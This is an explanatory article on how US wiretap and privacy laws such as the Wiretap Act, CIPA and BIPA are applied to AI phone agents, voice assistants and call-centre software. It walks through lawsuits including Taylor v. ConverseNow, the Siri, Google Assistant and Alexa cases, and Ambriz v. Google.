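# How eavesdropping and recording laws are being applied to AI systems that listen

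## What do the eavesdropping laws forbid, and whom can they be used against?

Eavesdropping laws forbid people to listen in on or record other people's communications without permission. The two that matter most in the United States are the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA) and the federal Wiretap Act of 1968, which legislators wrote with tapped telephone lines and hidden microphones in mind. Both allow the victim of an interception to sue for a sum fixed by law without proving a loss. Plaintiffs are now suing companies that make or deploy listening technology, including voice assistants, automated phone agents, meeting notetakers, website recorders, chatbots and camera-equipped glasses.

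One such suit, *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), concerns a phone call to order a pizza. Eliza Taylor of Oakland called a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave a name, an address and a credit card number to an automated voice that answered in the restaurant's name. According to the complaint, the voice belonged to ConverseNow, whose AI agent takes phone orders for restaurants at more than a thousand locations in 43 states. Taylor alleges that ConverseNow diverted the call to its own servers, recorded it and used such calls to improve its product, and that nobody told callers a second company was on the line. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the suit. The ruling means only that the facts Taylor alleged, if proved, could amount to a violation.

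The call shows what a plaintiff has to establish. The communication must have contents, meaning what somebody communicated rather than data about who called whom and when. Here the contents were the order, the address and the card number. Someone must deliberately acquire them with a device. Judge Susan Illston inferred intent because ConverseNow had tailored its system to Domino's phone and ordering software. The acquisition must also happen while the communication is under way. ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the conversation because the restaurant routes its calls to ConverseNow's servers, but the judge replied that callers dial Domino's and believe they are talking to Domino's. Finally, the consent the law requires must be missing.

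A vendor, the company that makes and runs a listening system, usually argues that it is only a tool of the deployer, the business that uses the system, and so is not an outsider. Judges disagree about when to accept that argument.

Taylor sued only under California law, probably because Domino's own consent would likely have been enough to make the recording legal under federal law.

### The federal Wiretap Act

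When Congress passed the Wiretap Act, it found that people were tapping lines on a large scale without legal authority or the consent of anyone in the conversation, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. The Act allowed the police to intercept communications under a court order and made most other interception a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) applies to any person, including a corporation, who intentionally intercepts a wire, oral or electronic communication, tries to do so, or procures someone else to do it. Knowingly using or disclosing the contents of an illegal interception is a separate violation, which matters to a company that trains a model on recordings.

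Intercepting a communication means using a device to acquire its contents, defined as its "substance, purport, or meaning". A wire communication, such as a phone order, carries the human voice at some point and travels at least partly by wire or cable. An oral communication is speech by a person who justifiably expects that nobody is intercepting it, such as a conversation at home within range of a smart speaker. Electronic communications include almost every other transfer of text, images, sounds or data, such as a message typed to a chatbot. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the contents must be acquired while the communication is being transmitted. Under that rule, someone who opens a stored message later has not intercepted it, though they may have broken a different law.

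The largest exception to the prohibition is one-party consent. A participant may record a conversation, and an outsider may do so with one participant's permission. That permission can be express or implied, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived manual for prosecutors. This exception defeats the federal claim for most business software, because the deployer is a participant and agreed to the recording when it bought the product.

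Plaintiffs therefore rely on the rule that one party's consent is not enough if the interceptor acted "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act" (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). The Ninth Circuit held in *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999) that the recorder must intend some further wrong, such as blackmail, and that an objectionable method of recording is not enough. Plaintiffs in suits over AI notetakers now argue that the further wrong is using people's conversations to train the vendor's models, according to MoFo, a law firm that advises companies on these claims.

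Other exceptions are narrower. Employees of a communications provider may intercept messages when necessary to deliver the service or protect the provider's property, but a telephone company serving the public may not monitor calls at random except for mechanical or quality checks. The definition of a device excludes telephone equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work, and hearing aids that correct hearing to no better than normal.

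Under section 2520 of the U.S. Code, a successful plaintiff can recover actual damages plus any profits the violator made, or a statutory sum if that is greater. The statutory sum is $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is larger. Until 1986 the minimum was $1,000, according to the Code's amendment notes. The section provides that a court "may" award these sums, and several federal appeals courts take this to mean that a judge can also award nothing. A defendant who relied in good faith on a warrant or a statutory authorisation has a complete defence, but a private company will rarely be able to use it.

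The 1986 revision may also have narrowed who can be sued. The older text expressly let victims sue anyone who procured another person to intercept their communications. The current text allows suit against the person or entity that "engaged in" the violation, and in *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* (2000) the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that victims could no longer sue for procurement. If that is right, a business that merely hires an eavesdropping vendor is hard to sue under federal law, even though hiring one can be a crime.

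### The California Invasion of Privacy Act

California's law, by contrast, requires every participant to consent. The Legislature's statement of purpose, in section 630 of the California Penal Code (2022), describes new eavesdropping devices as a "serious threat to the free exercise of personal liberties". Each offence has its own section, and the outcome of a case can depend on the differences between them.

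Section 631 of the California Penal Code is the wiretapping provision. Courts divide its one very long sentence into four clauses, which make it an offence to:

1. tap, or make an unauthorised connection with, a telephone or telegraph wire, line, cable or instrument;
2. read or try to learn the contents of a message without the consent of all parties, while it is in transit or while someone is sending or receiving it in California;
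3. use or communicate information obtained in either of those ways;
4. aid, agree with, employ or conspire with someone who does any of these things.

Most litigation over software relies on the clause on reading messages in transit, because the tapping clause names telephone and telegraph equipment and many federal judges apply it only to telephones. To prove a violation of the ban on use, a plaintiff must first show tapping or reading. In Taylor's case, the judge found that the complaint plausibly alleged at least a violation of the reading clause.

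A participant in a conversation cannot break section 631 by listening to it. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), where a man had taped his own phone call, a California appeal court reasoned that "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". This protects the restaurant as a party to the call but leaves the vendor open to suit as an outsider. The restaurant can still be liable under the clause on aiding, which applies to a business that helps an outsider listen. Bloomberg Law's *Domino's Recorded Customers Phone Orders to Train AI, Suit Says* (2024) describes an earlier suit over the same ordering system that named both Domino's and ConverseNow as defendants.

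Section 632 of the California Penal Code forbids using an electronic device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication unless all parties consent. It covers in-person conversations as well as calls. It also applies to participants, so a plaintiff need not show that the recorder was an outsider, but must show that the communication was confidential. The California Supreme Court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002) that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, whatever its subject. The section excludes public gatherings and open government proceedings.

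ConverseNow argued that this requirement was not met because "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". It relied on a ruling that a customer's online chat with Home Depot, about exchanges and pending orders, was not confidential. Judge Illston instead followed decisions in which customers had given financial details, and held that Taylor's name, address and card number were enough, "at least at the pleading stage". Her reasoning is in some tension with *Flanagan*, where the test is whether people expect to be recorded, not how sensitive their words are. Trial judges nonetheless treat sensitivity as evidence of what a caller would expect.

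In California, a call on a cellular or cordless phone does not have to be confidential to be protected from recording. The state added provisions against malicious interception of cellular calls in 1985 and of cordless calls in 1990, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*. In 1992 it added section 632.7 of the California Penal Code (2023), which forbids anyone to record a call involving either kind of phone without the consent of all parties. The California Supreme Court held in a 2021 case, summarised in midpage's *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc*, that the section applies to the parties to a call as well as to outsiders, rejecting companies' argument that it covered only outsiders. A lender had recorded an 18-second call to a man on a cordless phone, with no warning except a beep three seconds in. The court sent the case back for the lower courts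 to decide whether the beep gave enough notice for consent. Since most people now call from mobiles, a business that records its phone line in California needs either a clear announcement or a way to show that callers agreed.

Section 637.2 of the California Penal Code lets an injured person claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, and ask for an injunction. They don't need to have suffered actual damages. For 10,000 callers with one violation each, the $5,000 awards would total $50 million. The statute has included the words "per violation" only since January 2017, according to Faegre Drinker's *Courts Disagree About the Calculation of Statutory Damages*, and lawyers have argued over whether they changed the law or clarified it.

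Since 2015 CIPA has also restricted pen registers, which are devices or processes that record routing data, such as the numbers a person dials, but not the contents of the call. An amendment signed on 30 September 2026 ended private pen-register suits over websites and apps but left other CIPA claims in place (WilmerHale, *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law*, 2026).

### Other states and other claims

Roughly a dozen states require all-party consent for at least some recordings. Florida, Pennsylvania, Washington, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Hampshire matter most for listening software because their laws let victims sue. Counts differ because some rules depend on the medium. Oregon's rule is stricter for in-person conversations than for calls, while Nevada's high court has read that state's law to require everyone's consent on the telephone. The standards also differ. Massachusetts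 forbids secret recording, so giving open notice largely defeats a claim. In Washington, a party can obtain consent by announcing to the others, in any reasonably effective way, that it is about to record.

A company cannot avoid these rules by operating from a one-party-consent state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's staff in Georgia, where one person's consent is enough, recorded calls with clients in California. The California Supreme Court applied California's rule, although it declined to award damages for the past recordings. A vendor with customers across the country therefore has strong reason to design its product to meet the law of the strictest state whose residents may be on a call.

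Plaintiffs usually add claims that do not depend on wiretapping. The most common is intrusion upon seclusion, a wrong that judges developed and most states recognise. A person commits it by intentionally intruding on someone's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. No statute sets the damages, so the plaintiff has to prove harm, which can include distress. The plaintiff also has to show that the intrusion was highly offensive, and routine commercial data collection often does not qualify. In federal suits, plaintiffs may also cite intrusion as the tortious purpose that defeats one-party consent.

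The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, regulates measurements of a person's body, not the content of speech. Before a private company collects a voiceprint, a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker, it must explain in writing why and for how long, and obtain a written release. A company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that a plaintiff need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. In 2024 legislators limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. An ordinary audio recording is not a voiceprint, so BIPA applies mainly when software tells speakers apart by their voices.

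| Law | Whose consent | What it covers | What a plaintiff can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | One participant, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | Intentional interception of wire, oral or electronic communications | Actual damages plus the violator's profits, or $100 a day or $10,000, whichever is greatest |
| CIPA section 631 | All participants | Tapping telephone lines; reading messages in transit; using the results; aiding any of these | $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages |
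| CIPA section 632 | All participants | Recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications, including by a participant | Same |
| CIPA section 632.7 | All participants | Recording calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone, confidential or not | Same |
| Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania | All participants (Massachusetts bans secret recording) | Interception of calls and private conversations, with differences on electronic messages | Actual damages, with a floor of $100 a day or $1,000 |
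| Washington | All participants; an announcement is enough | Private communications | Actual damages, or $100 a day up to $1,000 |
| Illinois eavesdropping law | All participants | Surreptitious recording of private conversations | Actual and punitive damages, no fixed sum |
| BIPA (Illinois) | Written release from the person measured | Voiceprints, face geometry and other biometric identifiers | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional |
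| Intrusion upon seclusion | Consent is a defence | Highly offensive intrusion on private matters | Proven harm, no fixed sum |

### Why telephone statutes reach software

Section 631 applies to a person who acts "by means of any machine, instrument, or contrivance, or in any other manner", and its clause on reading covers any "message, report, or communication". Little in those phrases depends on a telephone. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), which the Privacy + Security Academy's *Minimize Risk Prepare for a Data Privacy Lawsuit* (2022) reprints, the Ninth Circuit wrote, "Though written in terms of wiretapping, Section 631(a) applies to Internet communications." The decision is an unpublished memorandum, so it does not bind later judges, though they often cite it.

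Before 1986, federal law covered only the "aural" interception of wire or oral communications, meaning interception by ear, so silently copying data from a line fell outside it. In the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, Congress deliberately changed this to "aural or other" acquisition and added electronic communications as a protected category. The amended wording readily covers a system that turns speech into text with no person listening. The same revision removed the identity of the parties, and the fact that a communication took place, from the definition of "contents".

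In *Flanagan*, California's Supreme Court directed judges to fulfil CIPA's purpose by "giving greater protection to privacy interests", a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026) quotes. This is unusual for a criminal statute, because under the rule of lenity judges settle real doubt about a criminal law's meaning in the defendant's favour. LoanMe asked the court to apply that rule, but the court declined because the law's text, history and purpose left too little doubt.

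The history also gives defendants a fair argument. California's legislators passed a new section each time telephones changed, in 1985, 1990 and 1992, which suggests that they did not expect the 1967 wording to cover new technology without new legislation. Only one section of CIPA mentions websites, and it concerns distributing confidential recordings online. The Assembly committee defended section 631 as a key protection but conceded that courts still find it hard to apply online. The California Supreme Court has not decided how far the section extends to AI vendors, so for now trial judges are deciding case by case.

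### How a class action moves, and why most rulings come early

Most of these suits are proposed class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. Many end up in federal court even when they are brought under California law, because a federal statute lets defendants move large class actions there if more than $5 million is at stake. At $5,000 per caller, a class of just over 1,000 callers passes that threshold.

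Defendants usually begin by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, ignores bare conclusions, and decides whether what remains makes a violation plausible, not just possible. Judges normally let plaintiffs who lose at this stage amend their complaints. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a suit over chat software, the court found the first complaint insufficient in 2023 but let an amended one proceed in 2024, after the plaintiff added details of how Salesforce used the chats to train AI models.

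A case that survives a motion to dismiss goes into discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. People outside the company learn what its software does with a recording only at this stage. A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury and not just a breach of the statute, and the defendant can contest standing at any time. The judge then decides whether to certify a class, which depends on whether the questions that class members share outweigh the ones that differ from person to person. Consent is the obvious difficulty, because if some callers heard an announcement and others did not, the defendant will argue that the court would have to examine each call. At summary judgment, the judge rules on the evidence if no important fact is in dispute. A case that isn't resolved there goes to trial.

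Few cases get that far. Taylor filed in January 2025 and waited more than six months for a ruling on whether the complaint was good enough to proceed. The next step was a scheduling conference. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally cannot appeal until the case ends, and meanwhile faces the cost of discovery and potential liability of $5,000 per violation, so many settle. The Assembly committee observed that businesses generally settle pen register suits hastily because the potential liability is so large. Defendants in suits over recorded calls have the same incentive.

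Appeals courts therefore hear mostly from plaintiffs whose cases a judge has dismissed, as happened in *Javier*, and conflicting trial-court rulings can remain in place for years. As the law firm Jones Walker notes of Taylor's case, this type of order does not settle who is right. It does show which allegations are enough to get a lawsuit to discovery, and many of them come from vendors' own marketing. Taylor's lawyers quoted ConverseNow's website, which advertised that its system learned from millions of live conversations each month.

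## What did the lawsuits over Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa establish?

Before plaintiffs turned to phone agents like ConverseNow's, they sued Apple, Google and Amazon over their voice assistants, Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa. Unlike callers to a phone agent, most of these plaintiffs were at home talking to their families, and they allege that a device in the room recorded them by mistake. The suits therefore depend on whether an accidental recording can count as an intentional interception.

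### How a wake word fails

A voice assistant waits for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Its microphone has to be on all the time, but the audio is supposed to stay on the device until a small program there detects the word. The device then streams what follows to the company's servers, where more powerful software interprets the request.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo speaker to see how it detected its wake word. The detector scored each sound from 0 to 1 for its likeness to the wake word. Above 0.57, the Echo lit up and began uploading audio. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or handling a call. A lower threshold catches more real commands, but it also lets in more sounds that only resemble the wake word.

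Amazon's servers then also checked for the wake word and stopped the stream if they did not find it. By that time the Echo had uploaded a second or two of audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the servers also detected the word by mistake, the upload could run to ten seconds or more.

The researchers played television shows, news and other audio to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of sounds that wrongly activated them. Earlier researchers had shown that a phone could mistake "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google". These tests explain well how false activations happen, but they used 2020 software and laboratory audio, so they provide little evidence of how often speakers activate wrongly in homes today.

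According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Alexa lawsuit, an Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month, or nearly once a second, whether it has heard its wake word. It is wrong roughly one time in a million. That fits the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three false activations per device per month, and hundreds of millions in total since Alexa's launch. About 1% of Alexa's recordings were false activations. The judge had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour at summary judgment, but on these figures, even a very accurate detector would record people by mistake if it ran all day in millions of homes.

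### The 2019 reports

In 2019 journalists revealed that the companies were paying people to listen to some of the recordings and check the software's transcripts. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reviewed more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings and found 153 conversations recorded without anyone saying the wake phrase. That is up to 15%, but it can't be compared with the 1% for Alexa because VRT's recordings came from the review programme, not from a random selection of everyday use. Google replied that reviewers heard only 0.2% of all recordings. The *Guardian* published a similar report about Siri that July, and customers sued Apple and Google within weeks.

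### Siri: *Lopez v. Apple*

Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the first complaint against Apple. In September 2021 he let an amended complaint proceed with claims for breach of contract and violations of the Wiretap Act and California privacy law. Apple agreed to settle for $95 million before trial, and Judge White approved the settlement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Final Approval Order* (2025).

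The settlement class covers people in the United States who owned or bought a Siri device and whose private communications Apple obtained, or shared with third parties, because of an unintended activation between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024. Claimants could seek up to $20 each for as many as five devices, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) reports that payments averaged about $8 per device and that only about 2.19 million of an estimated 85.2 million eligible people filed a claim. CIPA, by comparison, allows $5,000 per violation.

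That gap gives people a reason to leave a class and sue alone. Two law firms submitted exclusion requests for a list of class members, but Judge White rejected the requests. He found that they did not reliably reflect what those people wanted, and that the firms had given class members incomplete and misleading information.

### Google Assistant

The first complaint against Google also largely failed, because the plaintiffs had said too little about their conversations. In *Order re Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2020), Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of the twelve claims but let the plaintiffs try again. They had not shown that the speakers could reasonably expect privacy, because they had not described who was talking, where, or about what. Freeman thought the omission especially serious for smartphones, which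 people often use in public.

The plaintiffs added details about their homes in their third amended complaint. The Galvan family said they charged a phone and a tablet in the living or dining room by day and in the bedroom at night, and alleged that Google had recorded a "private disciplinary conversation" in September 2018. Judge Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found these details sufficient in her *Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Third Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2021). She let the wiretap claims go forward but dismissed the claims for fraud and under one California consumer statute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Claims Trimmed in Google Assistant Proposed Privacy Class Action* (2021). By then the plaintiffs had dropped their claim under CIPA section 631, which covers messages in transit, and relied on section 632, which covers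 conversations in a room.

In December 2022 Judge Freeman certified a class of people who had bought Google-made devices but refused to certify the classes built on privacy claims, according to PPC Land's *Google seeks approval for $68 million voice assistant privacy settlement*. The settlement Google reached in January 2026 covers both buyers of Google-made devices since May 2016 and a second class of Assistant users and members of their households whose communications Google recorded through false activations or disclosed to outside reviewers. Household members could therefore be paid for privacy claims that the judge had refused to let them pursue as a class.

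Google is settling the Google Assistant privacy lawsuit for $68 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) and Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026). Judge Freeman gave preliminary approval in March 2026 and set the final hearing for 1 October. Claimants share the fund under a points system, according to Levine's *$68M Google Device Privacy Class Action Settlement* (2026), so there is no fixed payment per person.

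### Alexa: *Garner v. Amazon*

The Alexa case has produced the most law because Amazon kept fighting it. Its outcome has depended heavily on who set up the device. Anyone who registers an Alexa device sees a screen saying that Amazon "processes and retains audio, interactions, and other data in the cloud". Judge Robert Lasnik relied on such notices when he dismissed the registered users' wiretap claims in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2022). He also held that Amazon is a party to commands that people deliberately give Alexa, so recording those does not violate the Wiretap Act. The remaining claims involved false activations that recorded people who lived with a device someone else had registered.

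In July 2025 Judge Lasnik certified a nationwide class of registered Alexa users under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, for claims that Amazon had deceived them about its recordings. He refused to certify a class of unregistered people for the wiretap claims because they had offered no way to count Amazon's unauthorised recordings of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025).

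Judge Lasnik dismissed the consumer claim on 31 March 2026, after less than nine months, because Amazon had told customers that false activations happen and why. He was willing to assume that Amazon had misled some people about keeping accidental recordings before 2019, and about deletion, since it kept transcripts after customers asked it to delete the audio. But the named plaintiffs could not show that this had caused them any loss. Nobody at Amazon had reviewed their accidental recordings, none of them claimed to have tried to delete any recordings, and they offered no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading.

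Three individual wiretap claims survived, brought by Lorlie Tesoriero of Washington, Ricky Babani of Florida and Caron Watkins of Maryland. A fourth plaintiff, Michael McNealy, lost. McNealy and Tesoriero each lived with a device that a spouse had registered. But McNealy and his wife had bought theirs together and he had let her use his name, so the judge treated her as his agent and held him to Amazon's terms. Tesoriero's husband had apparently bought and set up the device without her involvement, and the judge would not assume that he had acted for her.

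Tesoriero can sue only over recordings made before she joined the litigation in 2021. The judge reasoned that after that she knew about false activations and kept living with the device, which amounted to consent under Washington law. Companies therefore have a reason to tell everyone in a household, not just the buyer, how the device works. But the rule is hard on plaintiffs, because a person who learns enough to sue has to remove the device or lose protection from then on.

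Even her surviving claim would require a fact finder to examine the recordings one at a time, because Washington law does not count unintelligible noise as a conversation. In April 2026 the users asked Judge Lasnik to reinstate the class claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

A separate Alexa suit under BIPA, the Illinois biometric law, has got further as a class action. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025). Top Class Actions (2026) puts the class at roughly 1.2 million people. The opinion is sealed, but voiceprint claims are probably easier to certify as a class action than claims over stray recordings, because a company's own records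 should show whose voice it measured. As of early October 2026 the parties had not settled and had a mediation set for 29 October, according to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025).

### Can an accident be intentional?

The Wiretap Act forbids only intentional interception, which the Ninth Circuit takes to mean a purposeful and deliberate act rather than an accident or mistake. In 1986 Congress changed "willfully" in the Act to "intentionally", and the Senate committee's report explained that the interception had to be the person's conscious objective.

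Google argued that false activations are inadvertent by definition because they are a defect in the product. The plaintiffs answered that Google knew about the defect, had not fixed it and had not destroyed the recordings. Judge Freeman rejected Google's argument in 2020, according to *Court Sends Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit Back for a Redo* (2020) on Eric Goldman's blog. Ruling on the complaint alone, she accepted that an interception may be intentional if a company knows what is causing it and does nothing. In 2026, Judge Lasnik had evidence before him but left the question to the fact finder. Amazon had sold recording devices for people's homes while knowing that about 1% of their recordings would be false activations, and the fact finder was to determine, case by case, whether that made those recordings intentional.

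Amazon's position is fairly strong, because knowing that a product will sometimes fail is different from wanting it to. A carmaker knows that a few of its brakes will fail, but nobody would call the resulting crashes intentional. No company can eliminate errors entirely, so if knowing about them were enough to make them intentional, every always-listening assistant would break the law, however carefully designed.

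The plaintiffs' best reply is that the error rate is partly a choice. Someone set the Echo's threshold at 0.57, or 0.43 while music is playing, and in doing so decided how many unwanted recordings to accept in exchange for fewer missed commands. That is closer to intent than a brake failure is, but it isn't a decision to record any particular conversation.

The companies have more trouble defending what they do after the recording. Keeping the audio is deliberate once a server check has found no wake word in it. But the Wiretap Act forbids using a communication only if the interception was illegal, so Amazon argued that the claim over use fails if the recording was accidental. If courts accept this, the Act will not cover what companies do with accidental recordings, the step they control most easily.

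California law is stricter. CIPA section 632 also requires intent, but in *People v. Superior Court* (1969) the California Supreme Court held that a person meets this requirement by knowing to a substantial certainty that their equipment will record a confidential conversation. In *Rojas v. HSBC Card Services* (2018), a California appeal court used that test to revive a suit against an employer whose system had recorded an employee's personal calls. A company with millions of devices can be practically certain that some of them will record private conversations. It is much less clear whether it can be that certain about any one household. A ruling in the Siri or Google suits might have resolved this, but both settled.

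### What the settlements settled

A judge can approve a class settlement as fair to the class without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. The plaintiffs in both settled cases alleged that private conversations had led to targeted advertising, but no court ruled on whether that happened. Apple denied wrongdoing and says it has never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. The settlements create no precedent, but they bind the class. In the Siri case, Apple paid about $1.10 for each eligible person, and the roughly 83 million eligible people who never filed a claim lost the right to sue over the same recordings unless they had opted out.

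The companies made their biggest changes before any court had ruled. Many paused human review after the 2019 reports, as Schönherr and colleagues describe, and Apple and Google then made it opt-in. In 2021 Apple moved much of Siri's speech recognition onto the device, so the audio of many requests no longer leaves the phone. Apple made two smaller commitments in the Siri settlement, agreeing to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining the opt-in. The timing suggests that bad publicity did more than the litigation, but the suits came so soon after the news reports that their effects are hard to separate.

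In March 2025, by contrast, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo models keep their voice recordings from going to the cloud. It was then preparing a new generative version of Alexa.

### The 2026 suits over voice training

In the newest large group of voice cases, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have filed nine lawsuits in federal court in Chicago against Apple, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung, Adobe and the voice-software company ElevenLabs. They allege that the companies trained AI models on recordings of their voices without permission. According to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026), the claims rest on BIPA and on laws about publicity, consumer fraud and deceptive practices. They do not appear to be based on wiretap law.

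The choice of statutes makes sense because much of the material consists of broadcasts, podcasts and audiobooks that the speakers recorded for the public, so there was no private conversation to intercept. The BIPA claims are also difficult, because the plaintiffs will have to show that training a model involved measuring their voices in a way that could identify them.

The nine cases may not get that far. Apple's lawyers say the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet" and give no facts to suggest that Apple used them. Meta called the claim against it incorrect. As of August 2026 the cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all.

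## When AI handles or analyses a phone call, is its maker an eavesdropper?

A party to a conversation cannot break CIPA section 631 by listening to it. Amazon is clearly an outsider to a conversation between a couple in their own kitchen, but a company whose software answers a restaurant's phone can argue that it is part of the business the caller rang, because the restaurant put it on the call. The plaintiff tries to show that the company is a separate listener. In the main California rulings on AI call software, judges have let plaintiffs past the first stage, but a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a similar suit brought under the Wiretap Act.

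### A tape recorder and a second listener

Judges begin with two California decisions about ordinary telephones. In the first, *Rogers v. Ulrich*, the court held that Ulrich did not break section 631 by recording his own call on a tape recorder, even though he later played the tape to others.

In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked Clark to listen secretly to her phone call with her ex-husband, who later sued. The California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a claim. The court saw a substantial difference between repeating a conversation to someone afterwards and letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

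AI phone software resembles both the tape recorder and Clark. A business installs it for its own purposes, much as Ulrich used the recorder. But the software usually runs on another company's servers, and that company could use what it hears.

### The extension test and the capability test

The first of the two modern tests comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021). Noom, which sells a weight-loss app, used FullStory's session replay software to record visitors' clicks, scrolling and typing on its website so that visits could be played back. A federal judge held that FullStory was an extension of Noom because it captured and stored the data for Noom to analyse, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data itself. The judge compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers*. Under this extension test, a vendor is only its customer's tool unless it uses the communications for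 its own purposes.

Another judge in the same district rejected that approach in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), after the Ninth Circuit had ruled on prior consent and sent the case back. Javier had visited an insurance website that used similar software from ActiveProspect. The judge held that ActiveProspect could be a third party if it was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes, whether or not it did so, a rule known as the capability test.

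The judge relied mainly on the structure of section 631, in which one clause forbids reading a message in transit and the next forbids using the information. The extension test counts a vendor as an eavesdropper only when it uses what it hears. The judge reasoned that this adds a use requirement to the first clause and makes the second largely redundant. The judge also pointed out that the court in *Ribas* never asked what Clark meant to do with the conversation.

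These arguments are good but not decisive. The use clause still has a purpose under the extension test, because it also covers people who did no listening, such as a newspaper that prints a transcript of a call someone else tapped. The *Ribas* court did not ask what Clark was capable of doing either. Taken literally, its reasoning would make any separate company a third party, and a few judges apply that rule. Judge Susan Illston, who heard Eliza Taylor's suit over a pizza order, mentioned this third approach in a footnote and found it "less helpful".

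Each test also has a practical argument for it. Almost all business software now runs on somebody else's servers, and it would be odd if a shop could record calls on its own machine but made its supplier an eavesdropper by renting the same machine. Supporters of the capability test can answer that the caller loses control of the conversation as soon as an unknown company has it. The caller cannot check what that company does with it.

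Judge Illston cited a 2024 observation that a "growing number" of district courts had adopted the capability test. No appeals court has settled the question, so a vendor's chances can still depend on which judge hears the case.

### Google's call-centre software

Google sells call centres a service called Cloud Contact Center AI, which provides a virtual agent that talks to callers. When a human takes over, the service transcribes the conversation as it happens and suggests replies. Misael Ambriz sued Google in October 2023 over a call to Verizon's customer service line.

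In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint because section 631 exempts telephone companies, such as Verizon, and their agents when they act to operate the company's services. She did not rely on either of the two tests. Ambriz had alleged that callers would reasonably take the virtual agent for Verizon's own, in order to show that Google was hidden. Judge Lin reasoned that this also showed Google representing Verizon to its customers, as an agent does. She rejected the argument that the exemption covers only wiretapping a telephone company needs to do, because the text contains no such limit. She doubted that Ambriz could repair the complaint but let him try.

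Other plaintiffs then joined the suit. Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot were among the businesses using the service, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. In February 2025 Judge Lin refused to dismiss the amended complaint. ZwillGen, a law firm that advises companies, reports in *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) that she adopted the capability test for the structural reason given in *Javier*. Google's terms disclosed that it could use call data for its own purposes if the business client gave permission, which was enough to make it plausible that Google had the capability.

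Google replied that its contracts barred it from using the data without that permission. Judge Lin held that this ban did not change what Google was able to do, according to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025). This is the hardest part of the ruling for vendors, because companies usually rely on contracts to promise that they will leave their customers' data alone.

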